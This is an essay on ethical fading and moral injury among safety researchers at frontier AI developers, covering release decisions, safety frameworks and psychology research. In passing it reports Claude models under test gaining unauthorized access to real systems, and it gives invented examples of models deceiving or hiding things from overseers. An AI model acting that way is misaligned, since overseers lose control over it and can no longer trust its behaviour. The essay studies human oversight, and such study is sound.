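# Ethical fading and moral injury among safety researchers at frontier AI developers

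## Safety staff at frontier AI developers and the pressures on their judgment

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety staff work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of their employer's models. Some of them consider the dangers very high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

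Suppose a biologist joins a frontier AI developer because she fears that a chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon. Some years later, a new model is nearly ready and its test results are hard to interpret. She signs an assessment that calls the risk acceptable, a decision that would have troubled her when she joined. She could instead have resigned, or objected and watched executives release the model anyway. Signing may well be right. She knows more than she did, the safeguards may be better, and people can change their minds for reasons they would have accepted at the start. But she may have drifted, meaning that pressure moved her away from her stated values without any such reason. An observer will struggle to tell which of these happened, and she may not know herself.

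Research on ethical fading and moral injury is relevant to safety staff at frontier AI developers. Ethical fading occurs when a person stops noticing the ethical side of a decision and treats it as a business or technical one. Moral injury is the lasting psychological, social or spiritual harm that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent acts that violate their moral beliefs, or when someone they trusted betrays them by leading them into such acts. Researchers have hardly measured either in AI safety staff. They have studied nurses, soldiers, bank employees and volunteers in experiments, and how far those findings apply depends on what safety staff do in their jobs.

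### What safety staff do

Some safety staff test what a new model could help a malicious person do. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, in September 2026, Anthropic had experts in chemical and biological defense develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair also gives results for automated virology tasks and for hacking. Alignment researchers study whether the model behaves as its makers intend. They audit it for deception, monitor its use inside the company and look for training methods that produce bad behavior. Safeguards teams protect a finished model against misuse, for example by building classifiers (automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges) and paying outsiders who find a way past them. Policy staff advise governments. Anthropic's first *Risk Report*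 (February 2026) mentions advice on export controls and an analysis of the pros and cons of a California bill on frontier AI.

Safety staff exercise judgment well before anyone decides on a release. Testers choose what to test and how thoroughly, and weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing under its own rules and found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic (2026) lists the lapse in its log of changes to those rules and rates the risk of having seriously underestimated a model's ability as low.

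Someone at the developer then has to interpret the test results. Two of the chemistry experts who worked with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a 0. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable ability. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a variant of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company classified that result as inconclusive because the test no longer seemed to separate strong models from weak ones and because its targets were simulated people. Anthropic also could not be certain about known chemical and biological weapons, but there it took the cautious reading and treated the model as able to help a novice. For novel weapons it concluded,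 with some uncertainty, that the model fell short. Each of these judgments is defensible, but the company made them about its own product, mostly from tests it had run in-house. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out the threshold for automating AI research "requires assessments that are more subjective than we would like."

### Safety frameworks and safety reports

The thresholds come from a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which model abilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimized its risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development,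 whether or not the company plans a release. These rules are largely voluntary, though law has begun to overlap with them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to cover its duties under California's transparency act and the EU's code of practice.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained when it revised the framework in April 2025. Leadership can accept or reject the advice. According to OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (2025), a committee of the board oversees those decisions and can delay a release over safety concerns.

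Anthropic's process is similar. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's own specialists, such as the biologist in the example, assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues criticize the draft, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway.

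Safety work changes what the companies release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and held back general access until it had stronger safeguards. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a group of testers at first.

The frameworks also change. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The February 2026 rewrite separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally. In May it changed the threshold for novel weapons from a model that could "significantly help" dangerous actors to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says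 it made the change because the new wording better tracks the threat it has in mind. Three months later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), it reported that its models may give relevant actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi thinks that labs have mostly made good release decisions so far, but still wants them to honor a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because "you should expect rationalizations to occur as you rush to make releases." As with the biologist, the difficulty is that a company can arrive at the same revised rule because it has learned something or because the old rule has become inconvenient.

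A safety report, also called a system card, is published with a model and states its test results and risks. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers all its publicly deployed models together and has to explain why the benefits justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company can use these reports to signal that it considers risk across the industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. An employee could therefore help write such a warning and then go back to work on the next model. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the draft and then published the review, according to which senior people had argued for and against the change.

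### The pressures

Jacob Coxon, who worked on model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the safety work at both companies is inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not that it is fake. Coxon was not on the safety staff, but several of the pressures on safety staff are publicly documented.

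One pressure on safety staff is time. A system card has to appear with each release, so the people who test the model and write the card must work to the launch date of somebody else's product. Anthropic once required a full round of tests every three months. In 2024 it finished a round three days late, then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Two years later it published the August report even though it conceded that two of the criticisms in Claude's review would have merited a fuller answer if there had been more time.

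Competition drives the deadlines, and the companies have written it into their rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said in April 2025 it would consider releasing a model of "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk." If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model like its own, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument for safety, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The consequences of a safety finding can thus depend on another company's schedule. Anthropic also concedes that its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities."

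Labs pay staff partly in equity, which typically vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years. Nolan reports that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list on the stock market, at valuations that could exceed $1 trillion for OpenAI and approach $2 trillion for Anthropic. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its offering in June. Staff who find a reason to hold back a flagship model may therefore reduce the value of their own shares. Leaving can also mean giving up equity that has not yet vested. Coxon left two months before any of the equity would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of having nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

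Researchers who want to study the most capable models need access to them and a great deal of computing power, and their employer controls both. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and did not plan to release it. Much of the testing for a system card uses versions of the model that lack the usual safeguards and that the public never gets. An employee who resigns on principle loses this access along with the salary, and may have to abandon the line of research too.

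Confidentiality limits whom safety staff can talk to. Anthropic redacts its Risk Reports for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets and privacy, and to keep dangerous details out of circulation. It used to promise the full text to all staff with regular clearance, but since July 2026 it has promised it to at least 200 employees. For a separate report on sabotage by AI models, Anthropic showed the redacted text to an internal stress-testing team and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. Some outsiders see redacted material by arrangement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of the February report. For its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026), it had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An employee who disagrees with a published conclusion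 may be unable to show a friend or journalist the evidence behind the disagreement.

The last pressure comes from colleagues. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A researcher with doubts at such a lab works with people who agree about the danger, have thought about it for years, and have decided to stay. Shared belief does not always keep people quiet. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

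### The argument for a careful developer at the front

Many of these colleagues joined because of roughly this argument. Several companies will build very capable AI whatever any one of them does. If the careful ones stop, the others will continue, and the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The careful ones will also lose their means of doing safety research and their standing with governments. So it is better for a developer that takes the danger seriously to stay at or near the front.

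Anthropic gives this reasoning in its policy. Its February Risk Report adds what the company thinks it has gained from being at the frontier: safety methods that others now use, data on how people use AI that only a frontier company has, and credibility with policymakers "beyond what we would have (and deserve) otherwise." Anthropic does not think it should keep that position no matter what. For an individual, the argument has a second step, that a careful person in the job is better than a careless one. Coxon described staff at Anthropic as understanding the risks well and "locked in a race to get there first."

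### Nurses, officers and auditors

Most of the evidence on moral injury and moral distress comes from hospitals and armies, and auditing is a classic case for studying how pay biases judgment. Safety researchers, like nurses, often see a problem firsthand and have to carry out or live with someone else's decision. Like army officers, they belong to an organization with a mission, keep its secrets and depend on colleagues who believe in the mission, but unlike officers they can resign at any time.

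Of the three, the auditor's job is the most like that of safety staff, because both certify claims on which the fortunes of the company paying them depend. But auditors work for an outside firm, and independence rules generally bar them from owning shares in the companies they audit. Anthropic similarly bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, both organizations and individuals, from having a financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers also may not be related to, dating or living with anyone who works there. The policy does not set these conditions for the employees who draft the reports.

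The harm that safety staff fear most also lies largely in the future, may never happen and would be very large if it did. By contrast, a nurse who gives in to a bad order will usually see what happens to the patient, and an officer's worst decision happens at a particular time and place. Some of the harm that safety staff fear has already begun on a small scale. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. But staff can learn little about catastrophic cases from experience. If a release carried a 1% chance of disaster, ninety-nine of every hundred careless approvals would end well, and the person who gave them would have good reason to feel vindicated. Even plain mistakes can stay hidden. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run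 on the platforms where some 50,000 contractors talked to its models, and the company published its first Risk Report during that time.

Nurses and auditors also hold licenses that they can lose, and they answer to professional codes that their employers did not write. Officers swear an oath and serve under military law, which in many countries requires them to refuse a manifestly unlawful order. These obligations constrain them but also give them something to cite when they refuse. The job of AI safety researcher comes with no license or professional code. A researcher who refuses to sign can appeal to the few laws that apply, to conscience, and to the employer's own framework, which the employer can amend.

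## The theory of acting against one's values without noticing

A researcher can refuse work on grounds of conscience only if she notices that it conflicts with her values. Psychologists who study ordinary ethical failure think that people often do not notice such conflicts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the United States tightened its laws against deliberate corporate wrongdoing. In *The Social Psychology of Ordinary Ethical Failures*, Bazerman and Banaji (2004) welcomed the change but argued that it missed the vast majority of unethical conduct, because the people responsible do not realize they are acting unethically. They did not measure that proportion, but if they are even partly right, a lab cannot protect its judgment just by hiring sincere people.

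### Bounded ethicality

The economist Herbert Simon used "bounded rationality" for the limits that scarce time, information and mental capacity place on human decisions. *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest* (Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji, 2005) extended the idea to ethics, using "bounded ethicality" for systematic limits on people's ability to see that their own conduct conflicts with their values. The limits are systematic because the errors all favor a view of oneself as "moral, competent, and deserving." Someone who thinks she is moral expects to resist temptation. If she also thinks she is competent, she trusts her reading of the evidence, and if she feels deserving, she sees whatever she gains as fair. She then sees no conflict of interest to guard against.

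People can still spot such conflicts in the abstract and in others. In studies that Chugh and colleagues review, about 85% of participants rated themselves more objective than their average peer. When researchers taught participants about self-serving bias, they changed what they expected of other people but still trusted themselves. Joseph Berardino of Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron, expressed the same confidence in 2000, when he told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that auditors' professionalism kept them independent.

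Some conflicts of interest are visible, such as an auditor's dependence on a client's fees or a safety researcher's shares in her employer. Others are hard to see because they feel like loyalty or generosity. Simon observed that people who devote much of their lives to an activity come to value it more. By extension, a researcher who has spent five years at a lab may overrate how much the world needs that lab to stay ahead, and she will experience this as concern for safety.

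People most easily keep a flattering view of themselves when nobody can check it. Chugh and colleagues describe research in which people overrated their general concern for the environment but were more realistic about specific habits such as recycling. A safety researcher can likewise go on believing "I take catastrophic risk seriously" whatever she signs, but she can notice if she breaks a specific commitment such as "I will not approve a model that scores above 20%."

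### Ethical fading and its four enablers

Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, proposed a process that could produce this blindness. It begins with a cue in a person's surroundings, such as a financial incentive or a monitoring system. The cue prompts self-deception, which makes her more likely to treat the decision as a matter of business, law or scheduling and to weigh only the considerations relevant to that category. Her principles may be sincere, but they play no part in the decision, and afterwards she believes she upheld them. Tenbrunsel and Messick leave open whether the self-deception is conscious. A study of dishonest reporting in the US Army later borrowed the term "ethical fading".

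Dennis Gioia worked on recalls at Ford in the 1970s, when the company was selling the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. *Ethical Blindness* (Palazzo, Krings and Hoffrage, 2011) quotes the question he later asked: "Why didn't I see the gravity of the problem and its ethical overtones?"

Tenbrunsel and Messick name four enablers of self-deception. The examples from safety work that follow are invented.

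The first enabler is euphemism. Companies call their accounting "aggressive" and their layoffs "right sizing," and the tobacco industry fought to redefine addiction. Tenbrunsel and Messick accept that people need shorthand, but they object when it hides the ethical side of a decision, and still more when a description turns into a justification. A safety team might call an unexplained case of deception by a model a "known limitation," and a request to investigate it a "launch blocker." The first label makes an open question sound settled, and the second treats a safety concern only as a delay. The team could restate the issue in plain words and ask whether it would still make the same decision.

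The slippery slope combines two mechanisms. The first is numbing, in which people reproach themselves less each time they meet the same kind of dilemma. The second is what Tenbrunsel and Messick call induction, in which people reason that if yesterday's practice was acceptable and today's is barely different, today's must be acceptable too. A long series of such steps can lead to a practice that nobody would have accepted at the start. Numbing could explain why a reviewer is alarmed by the first transcript she reads in which a model hides something from its overseers, but logs the two hundredth in a spreadsheet without concern, though some of the change may just be the calm that comes with experience. Her team would be using induction if it cut a two-week testing period by one day for an urgent release, then treated thirteen days as normal when the next urgent release came.

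Tenbrunsel and Messick also describe three errors people make about causes. They blame individuals where a system is at fault. They see other people's choices as more changeable than their own, which moves the blame away from themselves. And they judge omissions more leniently than acts. Suppose testing misses a dangerous ability. The team concludes that one tester was careless, so it keeps a schedule under which any tester would have missed it. The researcher who signed the report thinks executives could have decided otherwise, but sees her own signature as a formality. She also didn't report that she had skipped one test for lack of time. She would never have written down a false result, but the omission may mislead readers just as badly.

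The last enabler is the limited way in which people see themselves and others. People imagine other people's experiences from their own position, so they cannot judge accurately how their conduct affects others. A safety researcher who uses a model every day to write code may picture its other users as people much like her. She knows the colleagues whose launch she would delay, but nobody who would be harmed if a stranger misused the model.

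As stated, this enabler is too general to explain much, since it applies to everyone all the time and ethical concerns fade only sometimes. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019) make it more specific in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, suggesting that high stakes, competition, uncertainty and anonymity each narrow negotiators' attention to their own side, which makes ethical concerns fade. Safety staff at frontier labs work under at least the first three conditions, but they are not negotiators, and Rees and colleagues say future research still needs to confirm the link.

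### Predicting, acting and remembering

*The Ethical Mirage* (Tenbrunsel et al., 2010) explains why people may not learn from such lapses. It divides a decision into three stages and a person into two selves, a thoughtful, principled "should" self and an emotional, impulsive "want" self. The "should" self dominates when people predict what they will do, because acting on their principles does not yet require them to give anything up. When they act, the "want" self takes over. When they look back, the "should" self returns, and they remember their conduct as closer to their values than it was. They base their next prediction on that memory, so experience does not correct the error.

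*Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) argues that self-interest works automatically, whereas understanding one's professional obligations often takes deliberate thought. This is one possible reason the "want" self tends to prevail in the moment, and it suggests that a tight deadline should favor self-interest by leaving less time for that thought.

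The theory implies that people overestimate how firmly they will object. In a 2001 study by Woodzicka and LaFrance, women imagined a job interview in which a man asked whether they had a boyfriend and whether people found them desirable. *We're not as ethical as we think we are*, from Notre Dame News, reports that 68% predicted they would refuse to answer. In a real interview, nobody refused, 52% ignored the harassment and answered, and 26% politely asked why the interviewer wanted to know. This gap between prediction and behavior does not show that the ethical side of the situation had faded. A candidate can know that a question is improper and still answer it because she needs the job. She is also the person being wronged, whereas a safety researcher who stays silent leaves the risk with others.

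The biologist who joined a lab because she feared biological weapons predicts on her first day that she would refuse to sign off on a dangerous model. She probably imagines a clear case, with an alarming result and a manager who wants to hide it. In the real case, the scores are mixed, the safeguard will probably work, the launch is on Thursday and she respects her colleagues. She asks what she can still achieve by Thursday, and settles for a stronger caveat in the report. A year later she remembers having fought hard. On this account, her first-day prediction was sincere but is weak evidence of what she will do.

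Tenbrunsel and colleagues describe the "want" self as impulsive, which fits this case badly in one respect, because release decisions take weeks of meetings and few people stay impulsive for that long. Rees and colleagues describe the researcher's position better. In their account, the person at the moment of action is pragmatic and asks, "What makes sense for me at this moment?"

### Moral disengagement and motivated reasoning

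A person can also notice that an action conflicts with her values and still do it. One way this happens is through what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, in which she sees the ethical question but settles on a convenient answer. *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability* (Codreanu, 2026) lists Bandura's eight mechanisms. People cite a higher purpose, use sanitized language, or compare themselves with someone worse. They attribute their actions to an authority's orders or spread responsibility across a group. They play down the consequences, deny the humanity of the people harmed, or blame them.

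Several of the forms of argument on Bandura's list resemble things a safety researcher might tell herself. "A less careful lab would do worse" compares her lab with a worse one, and "I only advise, leadership decides" places responsibility on an authority. But rivals may really be worse, and at several labs leadership does decide. People find these forms of argument convenient, and a convenient argument can also be correct, so somebody still has to check whether it is.

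Motivated reasoning, in which a person gathers or weighs evidence to reach the conclusion they want, is broader and often concerns plain facts. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, gives the example of Hewlett-Packard in the mid-2000s, when detectives hired to trace a leak impersonated board members to get their phone records. Company officials kept asking the legal department about this practice until they heard that it was not technically illegal, then gave that answer more weight than the more tentative advice they had received earlier. A safety researcher would do something similar if she reran every test that suggested danger and accepted the first reassuring result. She may know very well that the question is ethical, and want reassurance for that reason.

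Suppose someone asks the biologist, on the evening after she signs, what she decided. If the ethical question has faded, she might say the team finally agreed on the wording of section four. If she has disengaged, she might say the risk bothered her, but a rival would have released the same thing within a month. If she reasoned toward the answer she wanted, she would say the evidence turned out to be reassuring, and might not mention the three reruns. The remedies probably differ too. In the first case, a reminder that lives are at stake could help. In the second, she has already thought of that and needs someone to test her argument. In the third, she needs a rule, set before the tests begin, about how many runs count.

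The literature does not fully separate fading from moral disengagement, and real cases rarely fit the distinction neatly. Euphemism appears both among the enablers of fading and on Bandura's list of disengagement mechanisms. Codreanu calls fading a logical precondition of disengagement, yet also says that a disengaged person has recognized the ethical issue, and it is hard to see how both can be true of the same decision. To illustrate fading, Rees and colleagues quote a trader who knew that the returns of Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund were statistically impossible. But the trader's remark, "You'd stop yourself from wondering," sounds like it came from someone who had noticed the problem and chose not to look further.

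### How a 20% limit becomes 35%

The slippery slope is the easiest of the four enablers to put into numbers. Suppose a lab's safety framework allows it to release a model that succeeds on at most 20 of 100 dangerous tasks. Its current model succeeds on 20, and the next one succeeds on 23. The reviewers compare the new model with the current one, which has been on the market for months without known harm, and agree that three more successes make no real difference. They judge each later model the same way.

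| Model | Success rate | Rise over the last model | Points above the 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 20% | – | 0 |
| First new release | 23% | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 26% | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 29% | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 32% | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 35% | 3 | 15 |

After five releases they have accepted 35%, although no single step looked large. A reviewer who compared each model with the original limit would have flagged the first new release, at 23%.

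Chance alone can easily move a score near 20% by about 4 points, so her colleagues could fairly object that a 3-point rise, only three tasks out of 100, may be noise. If the framework allows a 3-point margin for noise, the fixed limit still flags the second release, at 26%. With a 10-point margin, it flags the fourth, at 32%. The reviewers' method measures the margin from the last model's score, so the allowed score rises whenever the model's score does, and nothing would stop the lab from reaching 50% after ten releases.

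The lab still has to decide how to respond to the flag. Perhaps 20% was too strict, or new safeguards have made 35% tolerable. In that case the lab can raise the limit openly and give its reasons, ideally before anyone knows the next model's score. Without a fixed limit, the lab can reach 35% without anyone deciding that 35% is acceptable. If the lab switches to a new set of tasks, 20% on the new set may correspond to a quite different score on the old one, so it should run both sets side by side for a while to keep the limit's meaning the same.

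The table shows that the lab's decisions drifted, but not what anyone was thinking. Ethical fading could explain the drift if the reviewers began by asking whether the model was safe enough, ended by asking only whether it was much worse than the last one, and did not notice that the question had changed. But a manager who knew that the reviewers would always let 3 points pass could have produced the same table on purpose.

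### Can anyone show that fading happened?

The main objection to the theory is that observers can call any decision they dislike "fading." If a researcher approves a release and insists that she thought hard about the ethics, an observer can reply that people who deceive themselves never know it, and no answer she gives will count against the charge. Someone who stays at a lab can likewise say that a colleague who resigned has lost sight of the harm of leaving the work to less careful people.

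Some findings fit ethical fading and a rival explanation equally well. In an experiment by Tenbrunsel, negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented their information more often than those who could win $1. Other researchers took this as evidence that people calculate the costs and benefits of lying, but Rees and colleagues suggest that ethical fading might also explain it. In *A dynamic and cyclical model of bounded ethicality*, Chugh and Kern (2016) concede that the original theory of bounded ethicality did more to describe the phenomenon than to explain the psychology behind it. Their revised version covers ethical as well as unethical behavior, so it could fit any outcome, and its value depends on specifying beforehand which one to expect. Chugh and Kern try to do this by making the result depend on whether a person feels that her view of herself is under threat.

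Palazzo and colleagues define ethical blindness more narrowly, which makes it harder to accuse someone of it loosely. A person is ethically blind only if she departs from her own values temporarily and without being aware of it, so the observer's values are irrelevant. If she was blind, she should return to her old values when her situation changes, and may be shocked by what she did. A former employee's shock would be weak evidence of fading, because memory is unreliable in this area and it is more comfortable to believe that one missed a problem than that one saw it and signed off anyway.

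Better evidence would require a record made before the decision. Safety staff could write down, before testing starts, which results would make them object and what kinds of new information would change their minds. If a researcher later approves a result she had said she would object to, and cites the kind of new information she had listed, she has probably just changed her mind. Fading is more plausible if she doesn't mention her earlier objection at all. Before showing her the old note, whoever runs the study should ask her to list the considerations she weighed. If she lists the ethical problem but explains it away, she has not undergone fading.

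Blind review would test whether deadlines and the previous model influence reviewers' judgment. Some reviewers would receive the results without the developer's name, the launch date or the last model's score. If they approved about as many models as reviewers who had this information, that would count against the idea that these cues distort judgment.

A lab could also give the same file to people with similar expertise and no stake in the release. If their verdicts differed from the staff's, that would be some evidence of fading, but the staff might also know more about the model. To address this, the lab could ask its staff to judge identical results that they believe came from a competitor. Chugh and colleagues hold that people recognize conflicts of interest in others more readily than in themselves, so the theory predicts that staff will be stricter with the competitor. If staff treated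 both models alike, kept to the limits they had written down, and raised the ethical questions without prompting, an observer who still called their decision "fading" would only be disagreeing with it.

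## The theory of moral distress and moral injury

Someone who sees that her work conflicts with her values may find that she can do very little about it. Research on moral distress, which began with nurses, and on moral injury, which began with soldiers, describes how people in that position suffer and how they behave afterwards.

### Moral distress

In 1984 the philosopher Andrew Jameton used the term "moral distress" for what happens when nurses know the right thing to do but their institution makes it nearly impossible. Epstein and Delgado's *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress* describes the case of Mr. Jones, an 82-year-old nursing home resident with dementia who kicks and punches the people caring for him. The nurses are confident that he needs some sedation, but his wife refuses it, and the doctors, who see him only briefly, don't realize how violent he is. The nurses are afraid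 but keep going into his room, and they feel that nobody is listening.

Jameton distinguished moral distress from moral uncertainty, in which a person does not know which principles apply, and from a moral dilemma, in which two clear principles require incompatible actions. Ethics training may help with uncertainty and dilemmas, but it does little for Mr. Jones's nurses, who already have an answer and lack the power to act on it. Jameton was thinking of constraints such as hierarchy, hospital policy and understaffing. Later writers added internal constraints, such as self-doubt and fear of losing one's job.

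Researchers have also questioned whether a nurse must know what is right to experience moral distress. Brown and Solbakk (2026) point out in *Moral distress* that a false belief feels the same as a true one, so they require only that she believes the action is right. According to the review *What is ‘moral distress’?*, some researchers also count the distress of staff who cannot tell which action is right. Brown and Solbakk think that the broadest definitions cover any distress with a moral cause and lose sight of a distinct experience, the collision of "I must" with "I can't." They argue that this collision can also occur under uncertainty. For example, a doctor treating a severely impaired newborn has to do something, even though every option might wrong the child. According to *Causes of moral distress among midwives*, Jameton acknowledged in 2017 that significant questions about the definition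 remained open.

Safety staff are often uncertain about a model but can still be sure what to do, so Jameton's 1984 definition can apply to them. A researcher might put the chance of serious harm anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, and that uncertainty may be why she is sure that her team needs two more weeks of testing. If an executive refuses, her case fits the definition. Only the broader definitions apply if she cannot decide whether a delay would be right. A colleague who believes that delay would hand the lead to a reckless rival could feel the same distress if the executive agreed to wait, so an observer cannot tell from distress alone which of the two is right.

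### Moral residue and the crescendo effect

Distress drops when the situation ends, but usually not to zero. If Mr. Jones has a stroke and goes to a hospital, his nurses no longer have to face him, but they remember that they were right and that nobody acted. The bioethicists Webster and Baylis called this remaining distress "moral residue."

*Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect* (Epstein and Hamric, 2009) models how moral distress builds up. Each unresolved episode leaves some residue, so the next one starts from a higher baseline. If, to use invented numbers, every disputed release adds 5 points to a researcher's distress and only 3 subside afterwards, her distress peaks at 5, 7 and then 9 points over three equally bad releases. The model has three possible outcomes: she may go numb and stop noticing ethical problems, object more forcefully, or burn out and perhaps leave.

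If residue simply accumulated, one might expect experienced nurses to be the most distressed. The review *Moral Distress Scores of Nurses Working in Intensive Care Units for Adults* reports conflicting results on this among intensive care nurses. *Exploration of the Association between Nurses' Moral Distress and Secondary Traumatic Stress*, a survey of mental health nurses, found less distress among those who had been in their post longer, and the least among senior nurses and managers. These results count against a simple crescendo but do not refute the model, because the most distressed nurses may already have quit and managers have more power to act on their judgment. Researchers would have to follow the same people over several years to test the model.

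Epstein and Delgado add that the problems in a unit tend to resemble each other, so staff meet a new case with a feeling of "here we go again." Frontier labs release models every few months, and arguments over testing time could easily recur in the same form. But the residue should build more slowly if safety staff sometimes win those arguments.

### Betrayal and transgression

Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston for twenty years, developed the idea of moral injury from their stories and from Homer's *Iliad*. In the poem, Agamemnon humiliates his best fighter, Achilles, by seizing the captive woman the army had awarded Achilles as a prize of honor. In *Moral Injury*, Shay (2014) defines the term by three necessary conditions: someone betrays "what's right," that person holds legitimate authority, and the stakes are high. People hurt in this way may lose the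 ability to trust and come to expect harm, exploitation and humiliation from everyone.

*Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz et al., 2009) moved the emphasis to the person's own conduct. Its working definition covers moral transgressions that a person commits, fails to prevent, witnesses or learns about. Shay illustrates this definition with a Marine sniper at Fallujah who found an enemy sniper in his sights with a baby strapped to his chest. The Marine believed that the rules of engagement allowed the shot and that he owed it to the men he was protecting. He fired and saw the round land. Nobody had betrayed him, and he may not have broken any rule.

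One event can involve both betrayal by others and a person's own transgression. A Marine who obeys an order to abandon a wounded friend has been betrayed and has also done something he may not forgive himself for. Litz and Kerig (2019), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Moral Injury*, hypothesize that other people's transgressions produce anger and resentment, while a person's own produce guilt and shame.

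Acampora, Munch-Jurisic and colleagues (2026) see a drawback in this change of emphasis. In *Moral injury research at a crossroads*, they argue that Shay and Jameton both located the problem in relationships and institutions, whereas the model that now dominates the field locates it in a conflict among one person's beliefs. Applied to a lab, Shay's version directs attention to whether executives keep their promises, and the dominant model to how a researcher copes with what she has done.

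### How a transgression becomes an injury

Litz and colleagues describe a causal chain. To illustrate it, suppose the biologist from the earlier examples leaves her doubts about one safeguard out of a risk assessment and signs it. A year later, someone gets past that safeguard and uses the model to make a toxin that kills people.

The chain begins with an act that severely and abruptly contradicts what a person believes about right conduct. The person must also recognize the contradiction, but can do so later. The biologist may have thought little of the omission until she heard about the deaths. Now she struggles to reconcile her belief that she protects people from biological weapons with her belief that she helped to hide a weakness in that protection. This dissonance is painful and takes up much of her attention.

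How she explains what she did largely determines whether she feels guilt or shame. If she thinks she made a bad decision in one rushed week, under pressures that would have affected most people, she may feel guilt. Guilt is about a particular act and often moves people to make amends or talk to colleagues. But she might conclude that she is a coward and always was. Litz and colleagues call this kind of explanation global, internal and stable, because she believes the cause affects everything she does, lies in her character and will not change. It produces shame, which is about the whole person and makes people want to hide.

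If she hides, she avoids the colleagues and friends who might have given her a fairer view of herself. As this continues, she becomes more certain that nobody could forgive her, and she condemns herself. Memories of the decision keep intruding, and she avoids whatever might trigger them, which isolates her further. In the worst case, she loses hope and harms herself.

The healthier explanation, that the circumstances were exceptional, closely resembles moral disengagement. If she says "Anyone would have done it on that schedule," she could be recovering or avoiding responsibility. Litz and colleagues would want her to acknowledge the act and accept responsibility before she forgives herself, and they warn therapists that a patient's harsh judgment of an act may be accurate. Her explanation is more suspect if she gives it before signing or never mentions the omission.

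### How well the ideas fit lab safety work

Shay's account fits quite well when a lab's executives promise that no model will ship without a certain safeguard, staff repeat the promise to friends and recruits, and the executives then ship a model without it and say nothing. The executives hold legitimate authority, and how high the stakes are for staff depends on how serious they believe the risks to be. But a changed rule is not always a betrayal. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, one employee could have seen a broken promise and another an honest correction. A researcher also depends less on her executives than a soldier does on an officer who can get him killed, which might make the injury milder.

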